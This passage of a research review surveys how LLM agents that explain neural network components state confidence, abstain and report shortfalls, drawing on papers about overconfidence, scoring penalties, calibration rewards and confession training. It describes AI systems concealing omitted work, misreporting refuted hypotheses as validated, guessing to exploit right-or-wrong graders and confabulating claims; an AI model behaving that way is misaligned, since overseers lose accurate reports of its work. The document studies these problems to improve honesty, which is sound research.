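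*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with three ways of prompting for confidence, but found the scores useful for ranking. Researchers would have to rescale the scores using cases with known answers before reading them as probabilities. Planted circuits could supply those cases, but the correction might not carry over to natural networks. Gemini, for example, described Khan and colleagues' planted circuits well but the Llama circuit badly.

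Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline based only on how many steps the agent had taken. Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

An agent's tools may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% in a version trained to search the web. On one set of math problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 89% in a version trained to run code. They attribute the difference to noisy search results and the definite feedback from running code. Patching also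 returns definite numbers, so its effect may be closer to that of code, but 89% confidence in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence.

An arXiv search found no test that scores an experiment-running interpretability agent's stated confidence against planted ground truth. The closest match is *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them, without running experiments. The researchers used models trained to hint at one of 20 secret words but never say it, and the oracle had to name the word.

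Four oracles named the right word 22–43% of the time. When the researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles almost always gave a high number, and one wrote "100" on essentially every sample. Ranking scores ran from 0.40 to 0.53. The oracles did have some information about their own accuracy, since the ranking scores rose to 0.64–0.81 when the researchers measured the probability each oracle gave to the label "very high" among five fixed labels.

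### Why hedging everything doesn't help

A prompt can lower an agent's confidence without making that confidence more informative. Kaddour and colleagues told some reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, and this improved calibration. But GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on correct fixes (11 points) as on incorrect ones (12 points). Because GPT was overconfident, subtracting 11 points from every estimate would have had much the same effect. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on correct fixes and 18 on incorrect ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger gaps would make the estimates more informative, but with 100 tasks neither gap is statistically significant.

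Claude also became too doubtful when judging unfinished work. Three-quarters of the way through a run, it estimated a 17% chance of success on average, while the true rate was 27%, and its ranking score was 0.52. Its confidence had fallen in 97% of runs, and the drop was slightly larger in runs that later succeeded.

The same applies to words. If an agent writes "may" in every clause, readers can find its weak claims no more easily than if it had written "demonstrates" each time.

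### Permission to answer "no clear function"

FIND, Haklay and colleagues' agent and HyVE all lacked an explicit option to report that the evidence showed no clear function. Adding one takes a line in the prompt. The best evidence that such a line could work comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question might ask how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight.

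Kirichenko and colleagues measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, but they doubt that the prompt fixes the models' reasoning about uncertainty. The models they tested are old, and they answered single questions without tools.

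Their results on reasoning models suggest why permission to abstain may not be enough. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

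*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed. A model earned credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but abstained on only 59.1% of the others. The hardest problem was conflicting evidence, with an average score of 28%. In one such task, a file's metadata listed its version as 2024, while the official registry listed it as 2025. Interpretability agents face similar conflicts, for instance when a head's attention pattern suggests a role that patching doesn't confirm. When the problem emerged during the run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent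 had seen it in a tool result.

The paired design would suit interpretability well. Researchers could give an agent a component's real results in one run and scrambled results in another, and credit it only if it explains the real results and declines to explain the scrambled ones.

An abstention option such as "no clear function" could mean that good experiments found no effect, that the results conflicted, or that the code crashed. These outcomes call for different follow-up work, so the agent should report them separately.

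### Errors avoided and correct answers lost

Abstaining avoids an error only if the agent's answer would have been wrong. Otherwise, the reader loses a correct explanation. Suppose an agent explains 100 components and gets 60 right. The table shows what could happen if it were allowed to abstain.

| Policy | Abstentions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
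| Abstains mostly on weak cases | 30 | 55 | 15 | 79% |
| Abstains at random | 30 | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| Answers only five easy cases | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The last policy is the most accurate when it answers, but it loses 55 correct explanations to avoid 40 errors. Abstaining mostly on weak cases avoids 25 errors and loses 5 correct explanations. Random abstention avoids 12 errors and loses 18 correct explanations.

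If a wrong explanation does as much harm as a right one does good, the four policies score 20, 40, 14 and 5 points. If it does four times as much harm, the second policy falls to −5 and the near-silent agent comes out ahead. An evaluation should therefore report the numbers of right and wrong explanations separately, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

### Keeping rival hypotheses open

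An agent that considers several explanations can design tests to distinguish between them, and it can report more than one if the tests are inconclusive. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that does this for sparse autoencoder features.

For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, such as how well a language model can use the hypothesis to predict activations, and averages the ranks. It then revises the hypotheses based on their weakest measures. If two clearly different explanations have similar support, it flags the feature as having several meanings and reports them all. For one feature, it kept both "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research".

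A refined hypothesis beat the original one-pass description for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These results are weaker than they look, because each comparison included one original and up to four refinements. With four refinements, if all five descriptions were equally good, a refinement would win 80% of the time.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) gives more direct evidence that testing and revising explanations helps. Its agents predicted the activations of hard-to-explain features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. This improvement doesn't show whether an agent can identify which of its explanations remain weak.

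Another flaw of ranking is that some hypothesis always comes first, even if all of them are poor. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give the full scores for a feature that responds to informal French. The fourth-ranked hypothesis outranked the original description, even though the prompts it predicted would activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. A minimum standard would fix this, for example by dropping any hypothesis whose prompts don't activate the feature more than their controls do.

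The rival hypotheses may also be too similar. All five for the French feature mention technology, a detail from the original description, so ranking them can't show whether that detail belongs. Adding "informal French on any subject" as a rival could show this. The agent can test what a feature does to the model's output, but that test is optional and doesn't affect the ranking by default.

### Matching each clause to an experiment

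An agent can also label each claim as observed, tested by intervention or extrapolated. Suppose an invented agent studies head 5.2 in a model that writes code, and reports:

> Head 5.2 is the quote-matching head. It finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string, so the model closes strings and brackets correctly in any language.

The run used 40 short Python strings. The agent recorded where the head attended. It then replaced the head's output with the same head's output on a matching string that used the other kind of quotation mark. It repeated this replacement for five other heads.

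| Original claim | What the run found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the opening mark | Attended most to it in 36 of 40 strings | Observed |
| Is the quote-matching head | Replacement switched the closing mark in 29 of 40 strings, and in at most 2 for each of five other heads | Tested by intervention, except that "the" implies that no other head does this |
| Copies the mark's type | No test of where the head gets its information | Extrapolated |
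| Handles brackets and any language | No test | Extrapolated |

An accurate version would read:

> Head 5.2 attended most to the opening quotation mark in 36 of 40 short Python strings (observed). Replacing its output with its output on a string that used the other type of mark switched the closing mark in 29 strings (tested by intervention). Doing the same to five other heads switched it in at most 2 strings each (tested by intervention). Head 5.2 may copy the type of the opening mark, but the run did not include a test of this (extrapolated).

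The revised explanation omits the claim about brackets and other languages because the run provided no evidence about it. The claim about copying remains as a guess that someone could test by blocking the head's attention to the opening mark and checking whether the model still closes the string correctly. Even together, the two supported findings do not establish copying, since a head can attend to one token while the information that matters comes from another.

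Both agents and workflows can misapply labels. HyVE, for example, passed refuted hypotheses to its next step as "validated". A transcript check could catch a false "tested by intervention" label, but it could not catch a test too weak to support the claim.

### Adding a critic

A critic is a second model that looks for faults in the agent's work. Goodfire describes three arrangements: a critic that reviews the finished work, one that watches the run and steps in when the agent takes a shortcut, and one that a researcher can chat with about an ongoing session. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcript of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in its code. Goodfire doesn't report how often its critics were right.

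In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the incorrect fixes at least a 70% chance of being correct, while bug-finding reviewers did so for 45%. In one task, a plausible one-line fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still discard the new data and gave it 25%. In another task, though, the bug-finding reviewer dismissed its concerns as minor and gave a failed fix 85%. The extra scrutiny also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

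A critic needs the transcript, and it does better with specific questions, as Yang and colleagues' detector did. For interpretability, a good question would be which simpler mechanism could have produced the same results. In the spam circuit case, that question could have led HyVE to consider that the layer checks each word on its own. Critics can also raise false objections, and an agent that gives in to them will withdraw correct claims. Evaluations should count these withdrawals together with unnecessary abstentions.

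### Agreement between runs

Agreement among repeated runs can serve as a measure of confidence in an explanation. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each oracle and used the share that gave the most common answer. For the secret word "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. At the default sampling setting, the four oracles' ranking scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.89.

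Agreement between samples measures how likely the next sample is to repeat the answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Agreement also depends on how much randomness the sampling allows. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the amount of randomness. With an interpretability agent, each sample would be a full run, so 20 samples would take 20 times as much compute as one.

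Goodfire treats agreement between agents as replication, which requires the agents' errors to be largely independent. Suppose an explanation is either right or wrong, and each run is wrong 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, three runs will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time, and a unanimous answer will be right about 93% of the time. Now suppose a shared fault makes every run wrong in 20% of cases, and the remaining errors are independent. Each run is still wrong 30% of the time overall, but all three are wrong about 20% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right only about 73% of the time. Adding more runs could not bring the rate of unanimous errors below 20%.

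Runs can share a fault in several ways. Agents running on the same model may all recall the same published circuit, or make the same guess from the same top examples. Runs that use the same tool are all exposed to its bugs, so every copy of MAIA that relied on the faulty image editor could have concluded that the bowtie didn't matter. When runs share a memory, agents can read another agent's mistaken note and build on it as an established result.

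Errors from different models aren't necessarily independent either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success or failure before any fix existed, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Under the bug-finding instructions, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

Disagreement between runs is often easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that at least one run is wrong or that the explanations are incomplete. Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs use different models, starting examples and code, have no access to each other's notes, and use tools that have already given the right answer on a planted circuit.

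## Training models to state calibrated confidence and admit shortfalls

Unlike prompts and workflows, training changes a language model's weights, and it can alter how the model behaves when it is unsure. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns about confidence therefore depends on how the grader scores answers. Nearly all the evidence on such training comes from models that answer questions or solve puzzles, not from interpretability agents.

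### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but a grader following its instructions could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

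*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, but it still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if no benchmark is part of its training.

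Better tools don't remove this incentive to guess. A model whose web search finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, and so does an interpretability agent whose experiments are inconclusive.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors, with a right answer still worth 1 and abstaining worth 0. To set a confidence threshold t, the grader makes the penalty t/(1 − t), so an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

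p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, as in the earlier example of abstention (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many questions. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four averaged negative scores, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

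The researchers also had the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary accuracy grading, it lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

These experiments changed the evaluation and did not train a model. Training on such a reward can fail in a way that the formula doesn't predict. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school math with one reward for a right answer and another for "I don't know". At first, 70% of the model's answers were correct, so abstaining gave a higher average reward than answering once the reward for abstaining exceeded 70% of the reward for a right answer. Ideally, the model would still have answered the problems it found easy. But an update on one problem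 also shifts the model's tendency to abstain on others. When the reward for abstaining was far enough above this threshold, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems.

Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for errors creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 for errors, and for this model 0.75 would have been just above the break-even point. Bottman and Oblomkov's solution is to start with a reward that favors answering, let the model improve, and only then make the alternative more attractive. They tested this on logic puzzles, where the model could either support its verdict with a checkable certificate or give the opposite verdict and be rewarded without a check. After the two-stage training, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles in all three runs. When it trained on the final rewards from the start, it never ended above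 47%.

Rewarding checkable findings too heavily also caused errors. Two models had to judge whether programs were correct or buggy, and could support a "buggy" verdict with an input that makes the program fail. When the reward for such an input was three times the break-even level, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

An interpretability agent studying a natural network would face a similar choice between reporting a specific function for a component and reporting "no clear function". A good experiment can support a specific function, but no finite set of experiments can prove that a component has none. Training that rewards "no clear function" too highly may teach the agent to give that answer for every component, while rewarding positive findings too highly may lead it to report functions for components that have none.

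### A reward for stated confidence

Abstention gives the reader only a yes-or-no signal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a probability with each answer. Their reward is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

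p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, brings this problem back because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would then earn more on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

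Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those of ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by stated confidence. As before, guessing gives a ranking score of 0.5.

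| Training | Accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy, and it improved calibration much more than prompting did. Prompting the model with right-or-wrong training to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model with the calibration reward reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

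Giving every answer 62% confidence would also bring the calibration error near zero. The trained model did better than that, with a ranking score of 0.69, but it still often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error was seven times as high. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question from these datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. In a version trained on math problems, a short warm-up on written examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 51% to 44%.

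### Confessions graded separately from the answer

A stated probability can indicate that an explanation may be wrong, but not what the agent left out, such as six attention heads it skipped. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) addresses such unreported omissions. In its method, as described in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer and earns a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well it did the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehavior.

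Grading the confession separately from the main answer is meant to remove the reason to hide a shortfall. If one grader scores a single report, an agent that admits to skipping six heads may lose points it could have kept by saying nothing. When the two are graded separately, the confession can't change the main answer's score. If an honest confession earns 1 point, a dishonest one earns 0, and the grader catches only 30% of concealed shortfalls, an agent that conceals a shortfall earns 0.7 points on average, less than the 1 point it would earn by admitting it. The grader must also mark down false admissions, because otherwise the agent could earn full marks by confessing to everything.

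Training a model to confess honestly could make it worse at its main task, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training a small set of extra weights to produce the honest report. These weights are switched off while the model writes its answer.

A confession also can't reveal an error that the model doesn't know about. If MAIA believed that the image editor had removed the bowtie, it could honestly report no errors and still be wrong. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 explanations are wrong, and it recognizes and confesses 14 of those errors. Of the 86 explanations without a confession, 26 are still wrong, so the absence of a confession lowers the risk of error only from 40% to about 30%.

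Confessions need their own reward because training that rewards only task performance has an unpredictable effect on honest reporting. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it with a reward only for solving the puzzle. Across 20 repeats of this second stage, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, so the training did not consistently make the model less honest.

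Very small differences in training can greatly change how often a model admits its failures. Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same saved state halfway through, changing only the random sampling, and the resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Adding a message that the answer had failed the check did not make the models' admissions more consistent. When a model said nothing, the results can't show whether it had missed its error or had noticed it and not reported it.

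Feng and colleagues did not test a confession reward. They reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed answers, though this somewhat lowered the smaller models' task performance. A developer who retrains an agent should therefore measure its honesty again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### What existing explainers learn from

A short arXiv search found no explainer trained with a calibration or abstention reward. Torrielli and colleagues say that such training, which others have proposed for activation oracles, would complement their own methods, but they did not try it.

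Existing training methods do not directly reward an explainer for stating how sure it is. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to reproduce reference explanations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) trains an assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations. The agent in *MechRL* (2026) searches for circuits and is rewarded for finding ones that are small and faithful to the full model's behavior.

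Rewarding useful explanations can increase unsupported claims. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that more than 75% of the claims from each of four released models were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. When they trained three more such models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

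The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two resemble the real surname, which may have helped the second model. Lek and colleagues' alternative reward, which asks the second model to recover the activation from noisy copies, slowed the growth in unsupported claims. It still didn't check whether the claims were true. (A claim missing from the source text could also describe something the model inferred, so these figures aren't a direct measure of false claims about the activation.)

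*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding accuracy. Its explainer reconstructs the source text from an activation and is trained to favor reconstructions that preserve the gist, the details, and the correct names and numbers. Invented names and numbers lower its score. The explainer recovered more information than earlier methods and invented patient names far less often in a test on clinical summaries. But a refusal gets zero for gist and detail, and the reward has no confidence term, so training still gives the explainer little incentive to leave a doubtful passage blank.

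Training data can also encourage guessing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that an earlier dataset did this because it included questions that probably couldn't be answered from the activations. They replaced it with questions about the model's later reasoning that could plausibly be answered from its activations. The new oracles were less vague and hallucinated less, although they still hallucinated often.

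Bauer and colleagues give a baseline that any model trained to abstain should beat. On a secret-word task, an oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. The filter discarded roughly 60% of the right answers along with almost all the wrong ones.

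### Deciding when an explanation counts as right

Damani and colleagues could compute c by checking whether an answer exactly matched the reference. Planted circuits could supply the reference for an explanation of a component. A program can also grade the tags in Khan and colleagues' benchmark by exact match, but descriptions can be partly right, and those received half a point in that benchmark.

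Half points change what the calibration reward encourages. Suppose an agent can write a vague description that is certain to score 0.5. If it states q = 0.5, its reward is 0.5. A specific description that is fully right with probability p, and otherwise wrong, earns an average reward of p², which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above 71%. The agent should therefore prefer the vague description even when the specific one has a 50% to 71% chance of being right. A stated 50% would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the description is half right or that it has an even chance of being completely right.

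Counting every partly right description as right would let the agent add false details to a correct gist without lowering its score. Counting them all as wrong would give a small slip the same score as a fabrication.

Even without half points, the reward favors vague claims. The claim "This head moves information between positions" might be 95% likely to be right and score 0.90 on average, while a claim about which information it moves might be 70% likely to be right and score 0.49. A better design would ask the agent a fixed set of questions about each component, such as which tokens a head draws on and what it copies, with a separate confidence for each answer. The agent could then be unsure about one detail without making the whole explanation vague.

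Free-text descriptions also need a judge, and the agent learns to predict the judge's verdict rather than whether the description is correct. If a judge accepts every right explanation and 20% of wrong ones, the agent scores best by stating 28% confidence in an explanation that has a 10% chance of being right. Researchers could correct for this if the judge's error rate were the same for all explanations. But a judge that is especially lenient towards fluent or familiar-sounding explanations would train the agent to write such explanations and state high confidence in them. Zhao and colleagues used the same language model to provide the training rewards and to grade the main results, so we can't tell from those results whether the explainer learned some of that model's mistakes.

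A calibration reward would also favor high confidence in guesses like the four Claude Code made without loading the network, if such guesses were usually right. Training on c alone teaches an agent to estimate how often it is right but doesn't teach it to judge whether its experiments support the claim.

### From planted circuits to natural ones

An agent that learns to state its confidence on planted circuits may rely on regularities that natural networks lack. For instance, it could learn that most MLP layers in the benchmark are mappers and that simple guesses usually succeed, which would leave it well calibrated on the benchmark but overconfident elsewhere. Gemini's descriptions scored 0.59 on Khan and colleagues' planted circuits but 0.20 on their Llama circuit, so an agent with Gemini's abilities that had learned to expect about 0.59 would have greatly overestimated its score on the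 Llama circuit.

Damani and colleagues' results also support this, since calibration error rose from 0.03 on one set of question-answering tasks to 0.21 on other question-answering tasks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) adds that explainers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, perhaps because the explainers rely on their own knowledge rather than on the activations. That finding concerns models that read activations directly, and it may apply less to an agent that runs experiments.

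The benchmark is also small for training, with 163 components compared with the 20,000 questions Damani and colleagues used. Researchers could compile many more programs into transformers, and should include components with no function, scrambled results and misleading correlations, so that abstaining is sometimes the right answer. To check whether calibration carries over to new circuits, they could leave whole families of circuits out of training and then test the agent on natural circuits whose roles people have established by intervention.

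Training an agent to report its own work honestly may be easier to extend to natural networks, because a grader could check the agent's confession against a protected log without needing a planted answer. Like other transcript checks, this would reward honesty about what the agent did but would not catch its wrong inferences.
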